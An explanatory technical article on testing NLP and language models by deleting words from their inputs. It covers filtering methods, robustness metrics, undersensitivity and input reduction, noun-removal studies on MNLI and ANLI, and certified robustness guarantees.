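A tester can also choose which words to delete by part of speech. *Adverb Is the Key* (2024) recommends deleting only adverbs, because they usually play a supplementary role. For example, deleting "strictly" from "The film is strictly routine" doesn't change the right answer. But one of the paper's own examples loses "more" and becomes the ungrammatical "a streamlined and thought out encounter than the original". Grammar software also often tags "not" as an adverb, so this rule also needs a list of exceptions.

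A different kind of test deletes a whole class of content words. For instance, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, remove all the nouns from NLI problems to find out whether models rely on shortcuts in the benchmark.

### Choosing how many

A tester can cap the number of deleted words or delete a fixed share of each text. In a ten-word question, a cap of one word and a rate of 10% both remove one word. In a 200-word article, the cap still removes one word, while the rate removes 20.

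High rates quickly become unfair if the deletions are random. Suppose that a question has $m$ words it cannot do without, and that each word has an independent probability $r$ of deletion. The probability that all $m$ survive is

$$(1-r)^m$$

If the answer depends on three words, the chance that random deletion leaves all three in place is 73% at a deletion rate of 10%, 51% at 20% and 34% at 30%. At 30%, even a perfect reader would fail about two thirds of the questions, apart from lucky guesses. Deletion does less harm to a long review, which may say the same thing several times, than to short factual questions and maths problems, which repeat little.

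It also matters whether the deletion rate applies to the original text or to what remains. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, describe deleting 10% of the remaining tokens from programming problems at each of ten steps. This would leave $0.9^{10}$, or about 35% of the text, yet they report that models passed 85% of the time with 90% of the prompt deleted. Whichever figure is right, the function's name remained and could reveal the task. When they replaced it with a neutral name, the median pass rate dropped to 65%. When this much text is deleted, an unchanged answer is not clearly a good result.

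### Checking deletions by hand

Moradi and Samwald checked their deletions one by one, which is unusual. They tested BERT and three other language models of the period on five tasks, deleting up to four randomly chosen words per text. Three annotators read the resulting texts. If a deletion had changed the correct label, they corrected the label where they could and otherwise discarded the text. They continued until they had 200 usable texts for each task and each limit on the number of deleted words.

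| Task | Texts read, one word deleted | Usable | Texts read, up to four deleted | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 221 | 90% | 435 | 46% |
| Sentiment | 238 | 84% | 452 | 44% |
| Finding names | 261 | 77% | 468 | 43% |
| Sentence similarity | 240 | 83% | 409 | 49% |
| Question answering | 219 | 91% | 351 | 57% |

Even with a single deletion, 9% to 23% of the texts were unusable. At a cap of four deletions, more than half were unusable in four of the five tasks. Some of the usable texts had corrected labels, so the share that kept the original label was probably even lower. Annotators spent about a minute on each text, or about 107 hours on the 6,437 texts with deleted words across all tasks and caps.

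On the texts that passed, the models still scored 9.8 to 19.5 points lower after one deletion than on the ordinary test sets, depending on the model and task. RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT, had the largest gap, scoring 94.0% on the ordinary film reviews and 74.5% on those with a word deleted. Missing information should explain little of this, because the annotators had removed or relabelled the texts in which it mattered. The comparison is rough, though, because the lower score comes from 200 selected texts and the higher one from the full test set. With 200 texts, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about six points.

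Moradi and Samwald also filtered their negation and synonym changes by hand. They did not filter character noise, such as swapped or missing letters, because they reasoned that people can still understand the text. A study largely supported this. Its 20 volunteers judged that 94% of the texts with character noise, repeated words or altered verb forms were understandable and kept their meaning.

For deletion, synonyms, negation and changed word order together, the validity rate (the share of perturbed inputs that people judge to have kept the original label) was much lower, at 39%. The volunteers judged that another 12% made sense but needed a new label, and that 49% no longer made sense. The study doesn't give a separate figure for deletion, so it doesn't directly contradict the annotators, who could use 77% to 91% of texts with one word missing. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that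 the annotators may have been lenient. Moradi and Samwald were also inconsistent in their filtering, because they put changed word order in the risky group for the volunteers but left it unfiltered in the main experiment.

### Checking deletions by sentence similarity

Improta, Liguori and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of AI Offensive Code Generators via Data Augmentation*, had too many texts to check by hand. They studied models that turn English descriptions into assembly code for security testing, and they sorted the words they deleted by their role in the description. In one of their examples, "copy 0x4 into the BL register", "copy" is an action word, "register" describes the structure of the code, and "BL" is a name. They deleted all the words in one category at a time, about 13% or 14% of the average description. For comparison, they replaced 10% of the words with close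 synonyms.

To check that the meaning stayed the same, they encoded each description as a vector before and after the change and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They used only changes that scored above 0.80.

| Change | Median similarity | Share above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.97 | 96.2% |
| Deleting action words | 0.92 | 95.0% |
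| Deleting structure words | 0.90 | 86.0% |
| Deleting names | 0.88 | 74.6% |

The order makes sense, since a programmer can probably guess the missing verb in "0x4 into the BL register". The word "register" is also redundant because BL can only be a register. But without "BL", the programmer can't tell where the value should go.

Deleting words lowered the accuracy of all three models tested more than replacing words with synonyms did. CodeT5+, the most recent, wrote correct code for 69% of the original descriptions, 42% of those with synonyms and 37% of those with deletions. For CodeBERT, the figures were 69%, 49% and 32%.

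A description can be similar overall and still lack the one name that determines the correct code, so the results don't necessarily show that the models cope worse with missing words than with unfamiliar ones. Improta and colleagues argue that a programmer could recover a missing name from earlier lines. However, they split the descriptions at random into training and test sets, so a test description would usually have come without the lines before it. They also call the missing details "crucial information" when explaining the models' failures, so at least some of those failures were unavoidable.

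Thirty-one people with a security background rated a sample of the changed descriptions. About 85% of the descriptions above the threshold scored at least 3 out of 5 for still matching the code. But a 3 meant only "some confidence", which is a weak standard if a single wrong register makes the program wrong.

### Deletion tests on recent models

Tests of newer models have often skipped this step. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compared autoregressive models with diffusion language models. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, writes one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked answer and fills it in over many steps, processing the whole text each time. In theory, processing the whole text could help the model work around a damaged word in the prompt.

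They matched the diffusion model LLaDA with Llama 3, and another called Dream with Qwen2.5, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of their nine types of noise deleted random content words at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The tasks were trivia questions, school maths problems and multiple-choice science questions. They summarised the damage with a robustness degradation index:

$$\mathrm{RDI}(r) = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_r}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

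Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's accuracy on the original prompts and $A_r$ is its accuracy at rate $r$. If accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, the index is 0.25. Because the index is relative, it can make a weak model look robust. On trivia, averaged over all types of noise, LLaDA had a lower index than Llama 3 (0.319 compared with 0.408), but it answered only 12.8% of the noisy questions correctly, while Llama 3 answered 32.3%.

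Yadav and colleagues combine the rates by taking the area under the curve of RDI against $r$. For word deletion, they break this area down only for LLaDA and Llama 3.

| Task | LLaDA (diffusion) | Llama 3 (autoregressive) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.196 | 0.259 |
| Maths problems | 0.560 | 0.766 |

The formula they print can't produce the maths figures, because an index of at most 1 over deletion rates up to 0.3 gives an area of at most 0.3. They probably rescaled the area into an average. If so, Llama 3 lost about three quarters of its accuracy on maths problems when content words were missing.

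They report no check that the deleted words were unnecessary, and their example of word deletion, "What is the of France?", is missing the word "capital". No model could know what the original question was, so a wrong answer is not a robustness failure. The difference between tasks also suggests that deletion removed necessary words. On maths, Llama 3's index was higher for deletion than for any other type of noise, but on trivia it was far lower for deletion than for every type of character noise. This could be because a maths problem usually needs all of its quantities, while a trivia question often contains more clues than it needs.

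A simple model shows how much this could matter. Of the questions a model originally got right, let $u$ be the share that deletion makes unanswerable, and let $d$ be the share of the remaining ones that the model now gets wrong. Ignoring lucky guesses and questions that the model newly gets right,

$$\mathrm{RDI} = u + (1-u)\,d$$

Only $d$ measures a lack of robustness. If half the maths problems became unanswerable, $d$ would be 0.12 for LLaDA and 0.53 for Llama 3. If none did, the values would be 0.56 and 0.77. LLaDA is more robust in both cases, provided $u$ is about the same for both models, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the size of either loss. But it doesn't show that diffusion models are more robust in general. Across all the types of noise, Dream, another diffusion model, did no better than Qwen2.5 on trivia and science and did worse on maths.

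Yadav and colleagues applied the noise to the whole prompt, including the instructions and any answer options. They also ran a smaller test that changed only the question, and LLaDA kept its lead. This addresses the concern about damaged instructions, but the noise can still remove a fact needed to answer the question.

The same problem affects their explanation of the failures. On the maths problems, a simple classifier could detect from the models' internal states whether words were missing, with 96% to 99% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the models detect the damage and go wrong later, while producing the answer. This is plausible for a misspelled word, but a model may detect that a number is missing and still have no way to recover it.

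The effect of deletion is even harder to isolate in Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, which tests models that summarise articles. They adapted the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. To make the models more robust, they penalised the parts of a summary that drifted furthest in meaning during training when the article changed. One test swaps letters within words and then deletes some of the words, and they report the results in a single "Typo" column. They don't give the deletion rate or say whether they checked if the deleted words mattered to the summary.

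Their main measure is calculated like the RDI, but with accuracy replaced by ROUGE-L, which scores how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. For BART, a small summarising model, on one set of news articles, letter swaps and deletions together changed the score by 0.06% with the new training method and 0.08% with SMART, an older one. On biomedical articles, ROUGE-L fell by 32% for a T5 model trained with the new method, compared with 5% for SMART.

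Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that falls in ROUGE on these articles may partly reflect valid rewording. That doesn't fit the T5 result well, because fewer than 8% of the words in its summaries changed. The good results are also hard to interpret without the deletion rate. News articles repeat their main points, so deleting a few words may leave the right summary unchanged, and the score should then stay stable. But if the deletions removed a name or figure that the reference summary mentions, an accurate summary of the shortened article should leave it out, and would lose points for doing so.

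## When words are removed and the answer should change but does not

In most deletion tests, the tester counts a changed answer as a failure. But if the deleted words determined the answer, the model fails by giving the same answer as before. A classifier that labels "The film is not good" as negative should switch to positive when the tester deletes "not".

Researchers call this failure undersensitivity. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) defines it alongside its opposite. If the model $f$ labels an input $x$ correctly, a changed input $x'$ is "obstinate" when $f(x') = f(x)$ although the correct label is different, and "fickle" when $f(x') \neq f(x)$ although the correct label is the same.

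Deletion doesn't always fit the second definition, because a shortened text may have no correct label. An NLI model can output "neither" when the evidence is gone, but a sentiment classifier with two labels must output one of them, so the tester can only check whether its confidence falls.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used erasure scores to find out how little text a model needs to keep its answer. A word's score is the fall in the probability of the model's original prediction when that word is deleted. Input reduction then works as follows:

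1. Score every remaining word.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. If the prediction is the same, go back to step 1. If it has changed, restore the last word and stop.

Scoring $n$ words exactly takes $n$ runs of the model. Feng and colleagues instead multiplied each word's embedding by the gradient of the output, which scores all the words in one forward and backward pass, and found that this selected the same words. To shorten the text further, they used beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions and tries deleting any of the five least important words, not just the least important one.

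They tested one model on each of three tasks: SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs; SNLI, a set of NLI problems; and VQA, a set of questions about pictures. They shortened the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or picture intact. For each task, they also asked one group of people to answer 200 examples that the model had answered correctly, and another group to answer the reduced versions.

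| Task | Average words left | People's score, original | People's score, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neither | | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The model gives the same answer to the original and reduced versions by design, so it would have scored 100% on either. In one SQuAD example, the paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. Reduction shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

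In a longer example, the failure begins with the first deletion. The paragraph gives the practice grounds of two American football teams, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Reduction deleted "Broncos" first, after which nobody could tell which team the question was about. The model's confidence in where the answer starts was 0.90 for the full question and stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 for the first five deletions.

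The SNLI results are less clear. If people had ignored the reduced text when choosing labels, their three scores would add up to about 100%. They add up to 141%, so at least some of the one- or two-word hypotheses still contained evidence about the label.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about meaningless input. To address this, they fine-tuned each model to answer normal examples correctly and to spread its probability evenly over the possible answers on reduced ones. Accuracy on normal examples barely changed, while the average length of reduced SQuAD questions rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and people's score on reduced SQuAD questions rose to 51.6. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened examples of the same length had no such benefit.

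Overconfidence may not be the whole explanation. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced SNLI hypotheses to a second model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This suggests both models had learned the same associations between single words and labels from the dataset.

The right response to a question like "did" is also unclear. The SQuAD model could not decline to answer, so an unchanged answer is not clearly wrong, but a confidence of 0.91 clearly is. One of the SNLI examples is a clearer failure. Its premise describes a man and woman dancing in the street, and reduction left only the word "dancing" in the hypothesis. If that word alone makes a claim, the premise entails it, yet the model still answered "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.71.

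In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) replaced words instead of deleting them, which avoids unnatural text. They used SQuAD2.0, a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, so models trained on it can reply "no answer". Their program swapped names in a question for other names of the same type, looking for a version to which the model gave the same answer with a higher probability. BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" when asked what the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline. When the program replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 98% to 99%.

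The search succeeded on 54.7% of questions for BERT and 34.5% for RoBERTa. Welbl and colleagues checked a sample of successful swaps by hand and found that 84% were proper questions that needed a different answer or had none. If the same share holds for all the successful swaps, BERT really fails on about 46% of questions. Adding randomly swapped questions labelled "no answer" to the training data cut the search's success rate against BERT from 54.7% to 18.9% without lowering BERT's overall score.

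### Removing every noun

Another approach is to remove a whole class of words, so that people can no longer follow most of the texts. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) did this with two NLI benchmarks, MNLI and ANLI. MNLI contains 433,000 pairs of sentences from many kinds of writing and speech. For ANLI, people wrote hypotheses over three rounds to fool a strong model, which was meant to keep out superficial clues to the label.

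Removing all the nouns from MNLI lowered BERT's accuracy only from 83.7% to 69.8%. Removing them from the first round of ANLI lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 43.7%, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Talman and colleagues concluded that more clues survive the loss of nouns in MNLI than in ANLI. They proposed removing word classes to check datasets, because a benchmark is a poor test of understanding if a model still does well on the corrupted sentences.

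Some sentences still justify their label after words are removed, though. BERT correctly labelled the pair "To be sure, not all are." and "Every single is a." as a contradiction. The sentences are nonsense, but "not all" and "every single" conflict.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the test in November 2026 with eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders (smaller models like BERT and RoBERTa). Four of the large models were open (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3). They used the other four (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7) through a hosting service. They did not train the large models on the task, and they asked for a one-word answer.

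Because the models start from different accuracies, they measure the share of above-chance performance that each one retains:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on the original items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the accuracy on the changed items, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. The score $R$ is 100 when accuracy does not drop and 0 when it falls to chance.

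OLMo 3 32B labels 89.3% of the original MNLI items correctly, which is 56 points above chance. When nouns are removed, its $R$ is 70, so it keeps 70% of that margin, or about 39.2 points, and its accuracy is about 72.5%. On ANLI, its original accuracy is 61.6% and its $R$ is 19, so its accuracy falls to about 38.7%.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | $R$, no nouns | $R$, no verbs | ANLI accuracy | $R$, no nouns | $R$, no verbs |
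|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72 | 81 | 56.1% | 24 | 66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 74 | 75.2% | 29 | 60 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 79 | 61.6% | 19 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 76 | 51.4% | 14 | 50 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 66 | 55.6% | 25 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71 | 71.4% | 26 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 64 | 57.7% | 25 | 58 |
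| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 50 | 63.6% | 23 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43 | 60 | 77.9% | 38 | 68 |

When nouns are deleted, every model that answers directly keeps 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size makes little difference, since the two OLMo models have similar values of $R$ although one is more than four times as large. Deleting verbs instead of nouns produces a much smaller gap between the benchmarks, and almost none for Mistral Large 3.

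Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, is the exception. It keeps 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. But the test used only the first 400 items of each task, so its MNLI figure has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, and one model is too few to show that reasoning is the cause.

### Correcting for a favourite answer

When nouns were removed, some models gave nearly every item the same answer. Muse Glimmer gave its most frequent answer to 63% of the original MNLI items and 96% of those without nouns. A model that does this scores close to chance even if its probabilities still contain information about the right label.

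Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore also compute centred accuracy. For each kind of perturbation, they average each answer's score over all the items, then subtract that average from the answer's score on each item before picking the highest. Suppose a model's log-probabilities average −0.3 for "neither" and −2.0 for "contradiction", but are −0.5 and −1.2 on one pair. The model's raw answer is "neither". After centring, the scores are −0.2 and +0.8, so the answer becomes "contradiction", because its score on this pair is well above its average. Centring doesn't use the correct labels.

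The correction raises the share of above-chance performance that DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps on MNLI from 22% (raw accuracy) to 49% (centred accuracy). It matters less for OLMo 3 32B. That model's published $R$ of 70 comes from centred accuracies of 90.8% and about 73.3%, which are slightly above the figures in the worked example. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 returned no answer scores, so their results are uncorrected and may be too low.

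Centring also affects what $R$ can show about undersensitivity. If a model most often answers "neither" when the nouns are removed, switching to that answer may be sensible, because a pair of unintelligible sentences rarely supports anything else. The switch lowers raw accuracy, while centring raises the score for traces of the old label that did not determine the model's answer. A high centred $R$ therefore shows that the text still contains clues to the label, but not necessarily that the model was wrong to keep its answer.

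### Leftover clues or memorised items

MNLI has been online for years, so a large model might recognise an item from its training data even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little support for this explanation. They searched OLMo's public training data for exact 13-word sequences from the benchmarks and found matches for 72% of the premises in the first round of ANLI but only 21% of those in MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation. They also compared items whose premises had matches with items whose premises did not. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and these went in both directions.

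A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 54.3% of MNLI correctly, compared with 42% to 43% of ANLI. If the hypotheses contained no clues to the label, it would do no better than guessing. Words like "not" and "never" are a large part of why it does better, because people who have to write a contradiction often just negate something.

They then called the items that this classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard". When they removed nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy MNLI items than on hard ones. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes the negations, Qwen and both OLMo models lost more on easy items than on hard ones. The hosted models mostly showed no such pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed.

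Their results for adverbs also fit this explanation, though they do not make the connection themselves. When adverbs were removed, all four open models kept less of their performance on MNLI (73% to 77%) than on ANLI (82% to 84%), the reverse of the result for nouns. Removing adverbs usually also removes "not", MNLI's best-known clue. Removing "not" also reverses the meaning of some sentences, which could account for part of the loss.

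The most direct test used 368 new items that no model could have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took the premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote the hypotheses for 316 items, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 under instructions to avoid known clues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items where the volunteers' labels matched those answers.

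| What the testers removed | $R$, MNLI-style items | $R$, items without clues |
|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

When nouns were removed, all eight large models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the other items. When only nouns and verbs were left, the reverse was true for all seven models tested; Grok 4.7 did not take this test. Memorisation can't explain these results, because the items were new.

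But the known clues don't fully explain the unchanged answers either. On items written to avoid those clues, the models kept 37% to 57% of their answers when the nouns were removed, well above the 14% to 29% for ANLI. The new items may contain other clues, such as words shared between premise and hypothesis, or may be easier, since the models labelled at least 93% of them correctly before any deletion. The items written to avoid the known clues also have longer hypotheses than the MNLI-style ones, so clues aren't the only difference between the two groups.

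Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list further limits. Most of the new items were labelled by only one volunteer each, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. They used one prompt for each task and only English data. Their search of the training data covers an earlier version of OLMo's corpus and would miss paraphrased copies. They also leave open why the hosted models follow the pattern on the new items but not on MNLI.

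They conclude that whether a model's answers survive the removal of words depends more on the benchmark than on the model. Models that differ widely in size and training show the same contrast between MNLI and ANLI, so the contrast probably comes from the data. The models can also draw the inferences properly, since they correctly labelled 93% to 98% of the new items without clues when the text was intact. A model might infer the answer from an intact MNLI pair and fall back on clues only when the nouns are missing, so its score on the damaged pair can't show which method it used on the original.

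A model can also keep its answer because it already knows it, rather than because of clues in the wording. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark. Models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they already knew the answers. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "yes" to a random question whose answer is "yes" than to one whose answer is "no". Answering from prior knowledge is a failure if the task is to judge the passage, but not if the task is to give a correct medical answer.

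### One word changed in a programming problem

Programming problems suit this kind of experiment because a program either passes its tests or fails. Ismailov and Asanova, whose deletion results showed how much a function's name can reveal, also changed single words in the same 50 problems. In one set of edits, another language model swapped a word so that the old solution should no longer work, such as "max" for "min". In another set, it replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical one. Each problem received up to ten such edits in a row.

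Six models from 2025 then wrote programs for the changed problems, and Ismailov and Asanova ran these programs on the original tests. A pass suggests that the model solved the old problem instead of the changed one. After the reversals, 46% of programs still passed, or 34% when the function was given a neutral name. After the technical substitutions, 56% passed with the original function name and 46% with a neutral one. One problem asked for the number of segments of "non-space characters" in a string. When "characters" became "phonemes", which are units of sound, every model still split the text at the spaces.

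These figures don't measure undersensitivity exactly. The models already failed 8% to 15% of the unchanged problems, so a program that fails the original tests may be broken. A program that passes them may also be correct for the new problem, if the tests fit both. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that they needed new tests for each changed problem. The phoneme example is also debatable, because a sensible programmer might assume the word was a mistake.

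The deletion results need similar caution. The study covers six models but tests deletion on only three: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their pass rate after the heaviest deletions was about the same as on the full problems. The instructions also required every model to return code, which ruled out responding with a question about the missing text.

### Testing in both directions

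A model that ignores its input would pass every test that rewards a stable answer. Chen and colleagues show that training for stability can push models in this direction. They trained BERT on MNLI with random synonym swaps, a method called SAFER, which reduced the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of antonym attacks, in which the label should change and the model keeps its answer, rose from 56% to 63%. They also trained BERT to represent synonym versions as similar to the original and antonym versions as different. Both rates then fell below those of the ordinary model, to about 26% for synonyms and 34% for antonyms.

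A deletion test therefore needs some items whose label should stay the same and some whose label should change, with a separate score for each group. A combined score would hide the difference between a model that handles both groups fairly well and one that never changes its answer. Deletions that should change the label are most useful when the new label is definite, because the tester can then check that the model's answer is correct and not just different.

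If deleting words makes a question unanswerable, the tester has to decide what counts as a good response. *RealFin* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, removes necessary facts from multiple-choice questions and finds that models often still choose a specific option. If that option matches the original answer key, an ordinary scoring program marks it correct, so the model gets credit for the fault the test should detect. One remedy is to replace the correct option with "None of the above".

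In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score free-form answers in more detail. Their benchmark has 274 human-checked reasoning problems, each with a missing or altered fact. Asking for the fact scores highest, then giving a formula with the unknown left in, then declining to answer. Inventing a value without saying so scores lowest. When they trained a version of Qwen3-8B only on solvable problems, its score fell from 22.8 to 8.7, although its accuracy on ordinary maths rose. Including problems with missing facts in the training raised the score to 51.7 but lowered results on a standard set of school maths problems by about two points.

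*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes an automatic way to get both kinds of item. A program removes one sentence containing a number from a maths problem, and a language model judges whether the problem is still solvable. The model under test should give the original answer if the problem is still solvable, and should not give a definite answer if it isn't. The judge will sometimes be wrong. When Tong and colleagues compared a similar automatic filter with human labels on 556 problems, it was right 93% of the time. At that rate, a test of 1,000 items would have about 70 in the wrong group, so a tester who wants to detect small differences between models still has to read the items.

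## Guarantees that cover every possible deletion

A deletion test covers only the deletions that the tester tries. A 20-word sentence has more than a million shortened versions, and a model that passes on a few hundred of them may fail on another. A certificate is a proof that, for one input, the model's output has some property for every deletion up to a limit.

Researchers have proved such guarantees either by calculating bounds on the values inside the network or by building a new classifier from many runs of the original.

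### Enclosing every shortened input in a box

Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, set out to prove that a model was free of undersensitivity on a given NLI pair. If the model gives the full text $x$ the label $\hat{y}$, the property they verify is

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') \le P(\hat{y} \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ made by deleting words from } x$$

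Deleting words must not make the model more confident in its original answer. Ordinary models often break this rule. For a fifth of the pairs in SNLI, one such model was at least as confident after 78% or more of the premise was deleted.

Their method, interval bound propagation, stores the lowest and highest values that each number in a layer of the network could take. Together these ranges form a box. If $x_1$ lies between 1 and 5 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2, then $2x_1 - x_2$ must lie between 0 and 10. Repeating this arithmetic layer by layer gives an upper limit on $P(\hat{y} \mid x')$ for all the shortened texts at once. If the limit is no higher than $P(\hat{y} \mid x)$, the property holds. If it is higher, the result is unknown, because the box may include values that none of the shortened texts produce.

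The difficulty is the first box, which needs a fixed number of entries, while deletion changes the length of the text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) gives this as the reason that interval bounds can't normally handle insertions and deletions. Welbl and colleagues got round it by choosing a simple architecture, the decomposable attention model, which works as follows:

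1. Each word gets a vector that doesn't depend on its neighbours.
2. The model pairs each word with a weighted average of the words in the other sentence.
3. A small network turns each pair into a vector of positive numbers.
4. The model adds up these vectors for each sentence, and another small network turns the two sums into scores for the three labels.

Deleting a premise word removes one term from the premise's sum. It also changes the weights in the averages paired with the hypothesis words, but a weighted average always stays within the range of the values it averages. The sum is also easy to bound. If three premise words contribute 3, 1 and 2 to one entry of the vector, the full sum is 6. Deleting only the word that contributes 1 leaves 5, and keeping only that word leaves 1, so the sum for any shortened premise with at least one word is between 1 and 5.

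However, the box treats each entry separately. The highest value of one entry may come from deleting one word and the highest value of another entry from deleting a different word, so the box contains combinations of values that no real deletion produces. Each further layer adds more of these combinations, which is one reason Welbl and colleagues did not verify BERT.

### What the bounds could prove

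The "proved" columns in this table give the share of pairs where the model's label is correct and the proof succeeds. The "at most" columns give the share where the label is correct and a beam search found no violation. The true rate lies between the two.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | Proved | At most | MNLI accuracy | Proved | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 60.0% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
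| On bad deletions found by beam search | 76.1% | 5.5% | 23.8% | 58.7% | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| To satisfy the interval bounds | 75.5% | 18.4% | 19.3% | 45.0% | 17.4% | 19.1% |

For the ordinary model the two figures are close, so nearly all the missing proofs reflect real violations. The gap is much larger for the model trained on bad deletions. On SNLI texts of up to 12 tokens, where the team could try almost every deletion, this model satisfied the property with a correct label on 31.9% of texts, but the bounds proved it for only 5.1%. The model trained for the bounds satisfied it on 20.7% of texts, and the bounds proved it for 19.3%. On short texts, then, training for the bounds made the property easier to prove, but the resulting model satisfied it less often than the model trained on bad deletions.

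The proofs for 300 pairs took 3 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 2 seconds to run the model normally. Beam search took 505 seconds, and trying up to 200,000 deletions per pair took almost 13 hours.

But the property is a weak standard. A model that ignored the premise would always satisfy it, because deleting words from the premise would never change the model's confidence. The simple classifier that labelled 54.3% of MNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone would beat every model in the table on this measure. The property is also doubtful for pairs labelled "neither", since removing evidence from the premise should often make that answer more certain. Welbl and colleagues mention one kind of exception, words like "somewhat", and consider it very rare. They chose a cautious rule because it is hard to state in general how confidence should change.

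### Voting over randomly shortened copies

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, avoid looking inside the network. They adapt randomized smoothing, a method that certifies image classifiers by adding random noise to many copies of a picture, and use deletion as the noise:

1. Make many copies of the text, deleting each word of each copy with probability $p$.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
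3. Output the label with the most votes.

The guarantee applies to this voting classifier and not to the original one. To see where it comes from, let $\mu$ be the winning label's share of the vote, and suppose that someone deletes $r$ particular words from the text. In a random copy of the full text, all $r$ of those words disappear with probability $p^r$. What remains is then exactly a random copy of the shortened text. If the other labels have a share $1-\mu'$ of the shortened text's vote, they must have at least $p^r(1-\mu')$ of the full text's vote, so

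$$1 - \mu' \le \frac{1-\mu}{p^r}$$

The label cannot change as long as the right-hand side is below one half. Replacements are harder to guarantee against, because the copies that keep a replaced word could all get a different label. After $r$ edits of any kind (deletions, insertions or replacements), the winning label still has at least $\mu - 1 + p^r$ of the vote.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the method to text classification with more than two labels. Let $\mu_1$ be a lower limit on the winner's share and $\mu_2$ an upper limit on the runner-up's. The certified radius, the number of edits that cannot change the vote, is

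$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \frac{2 + \mu_2 - \mu_1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the program deletes 80% of words and the vote is 95% to 5%. The fraction is 0.55, and $\log_{0.8} 0.55$ is about 2.7, so no two edits can change the result. If the edits are all deletions, the earlier inequality gives a much larger radius of ten, since $0.05/0.8^{10}$ is 0.47 and $0.05/0.8^{11}$ is 0.58. (Both papers list this case under insertions, because they count the edits that turn the changed text back into the tested one.)

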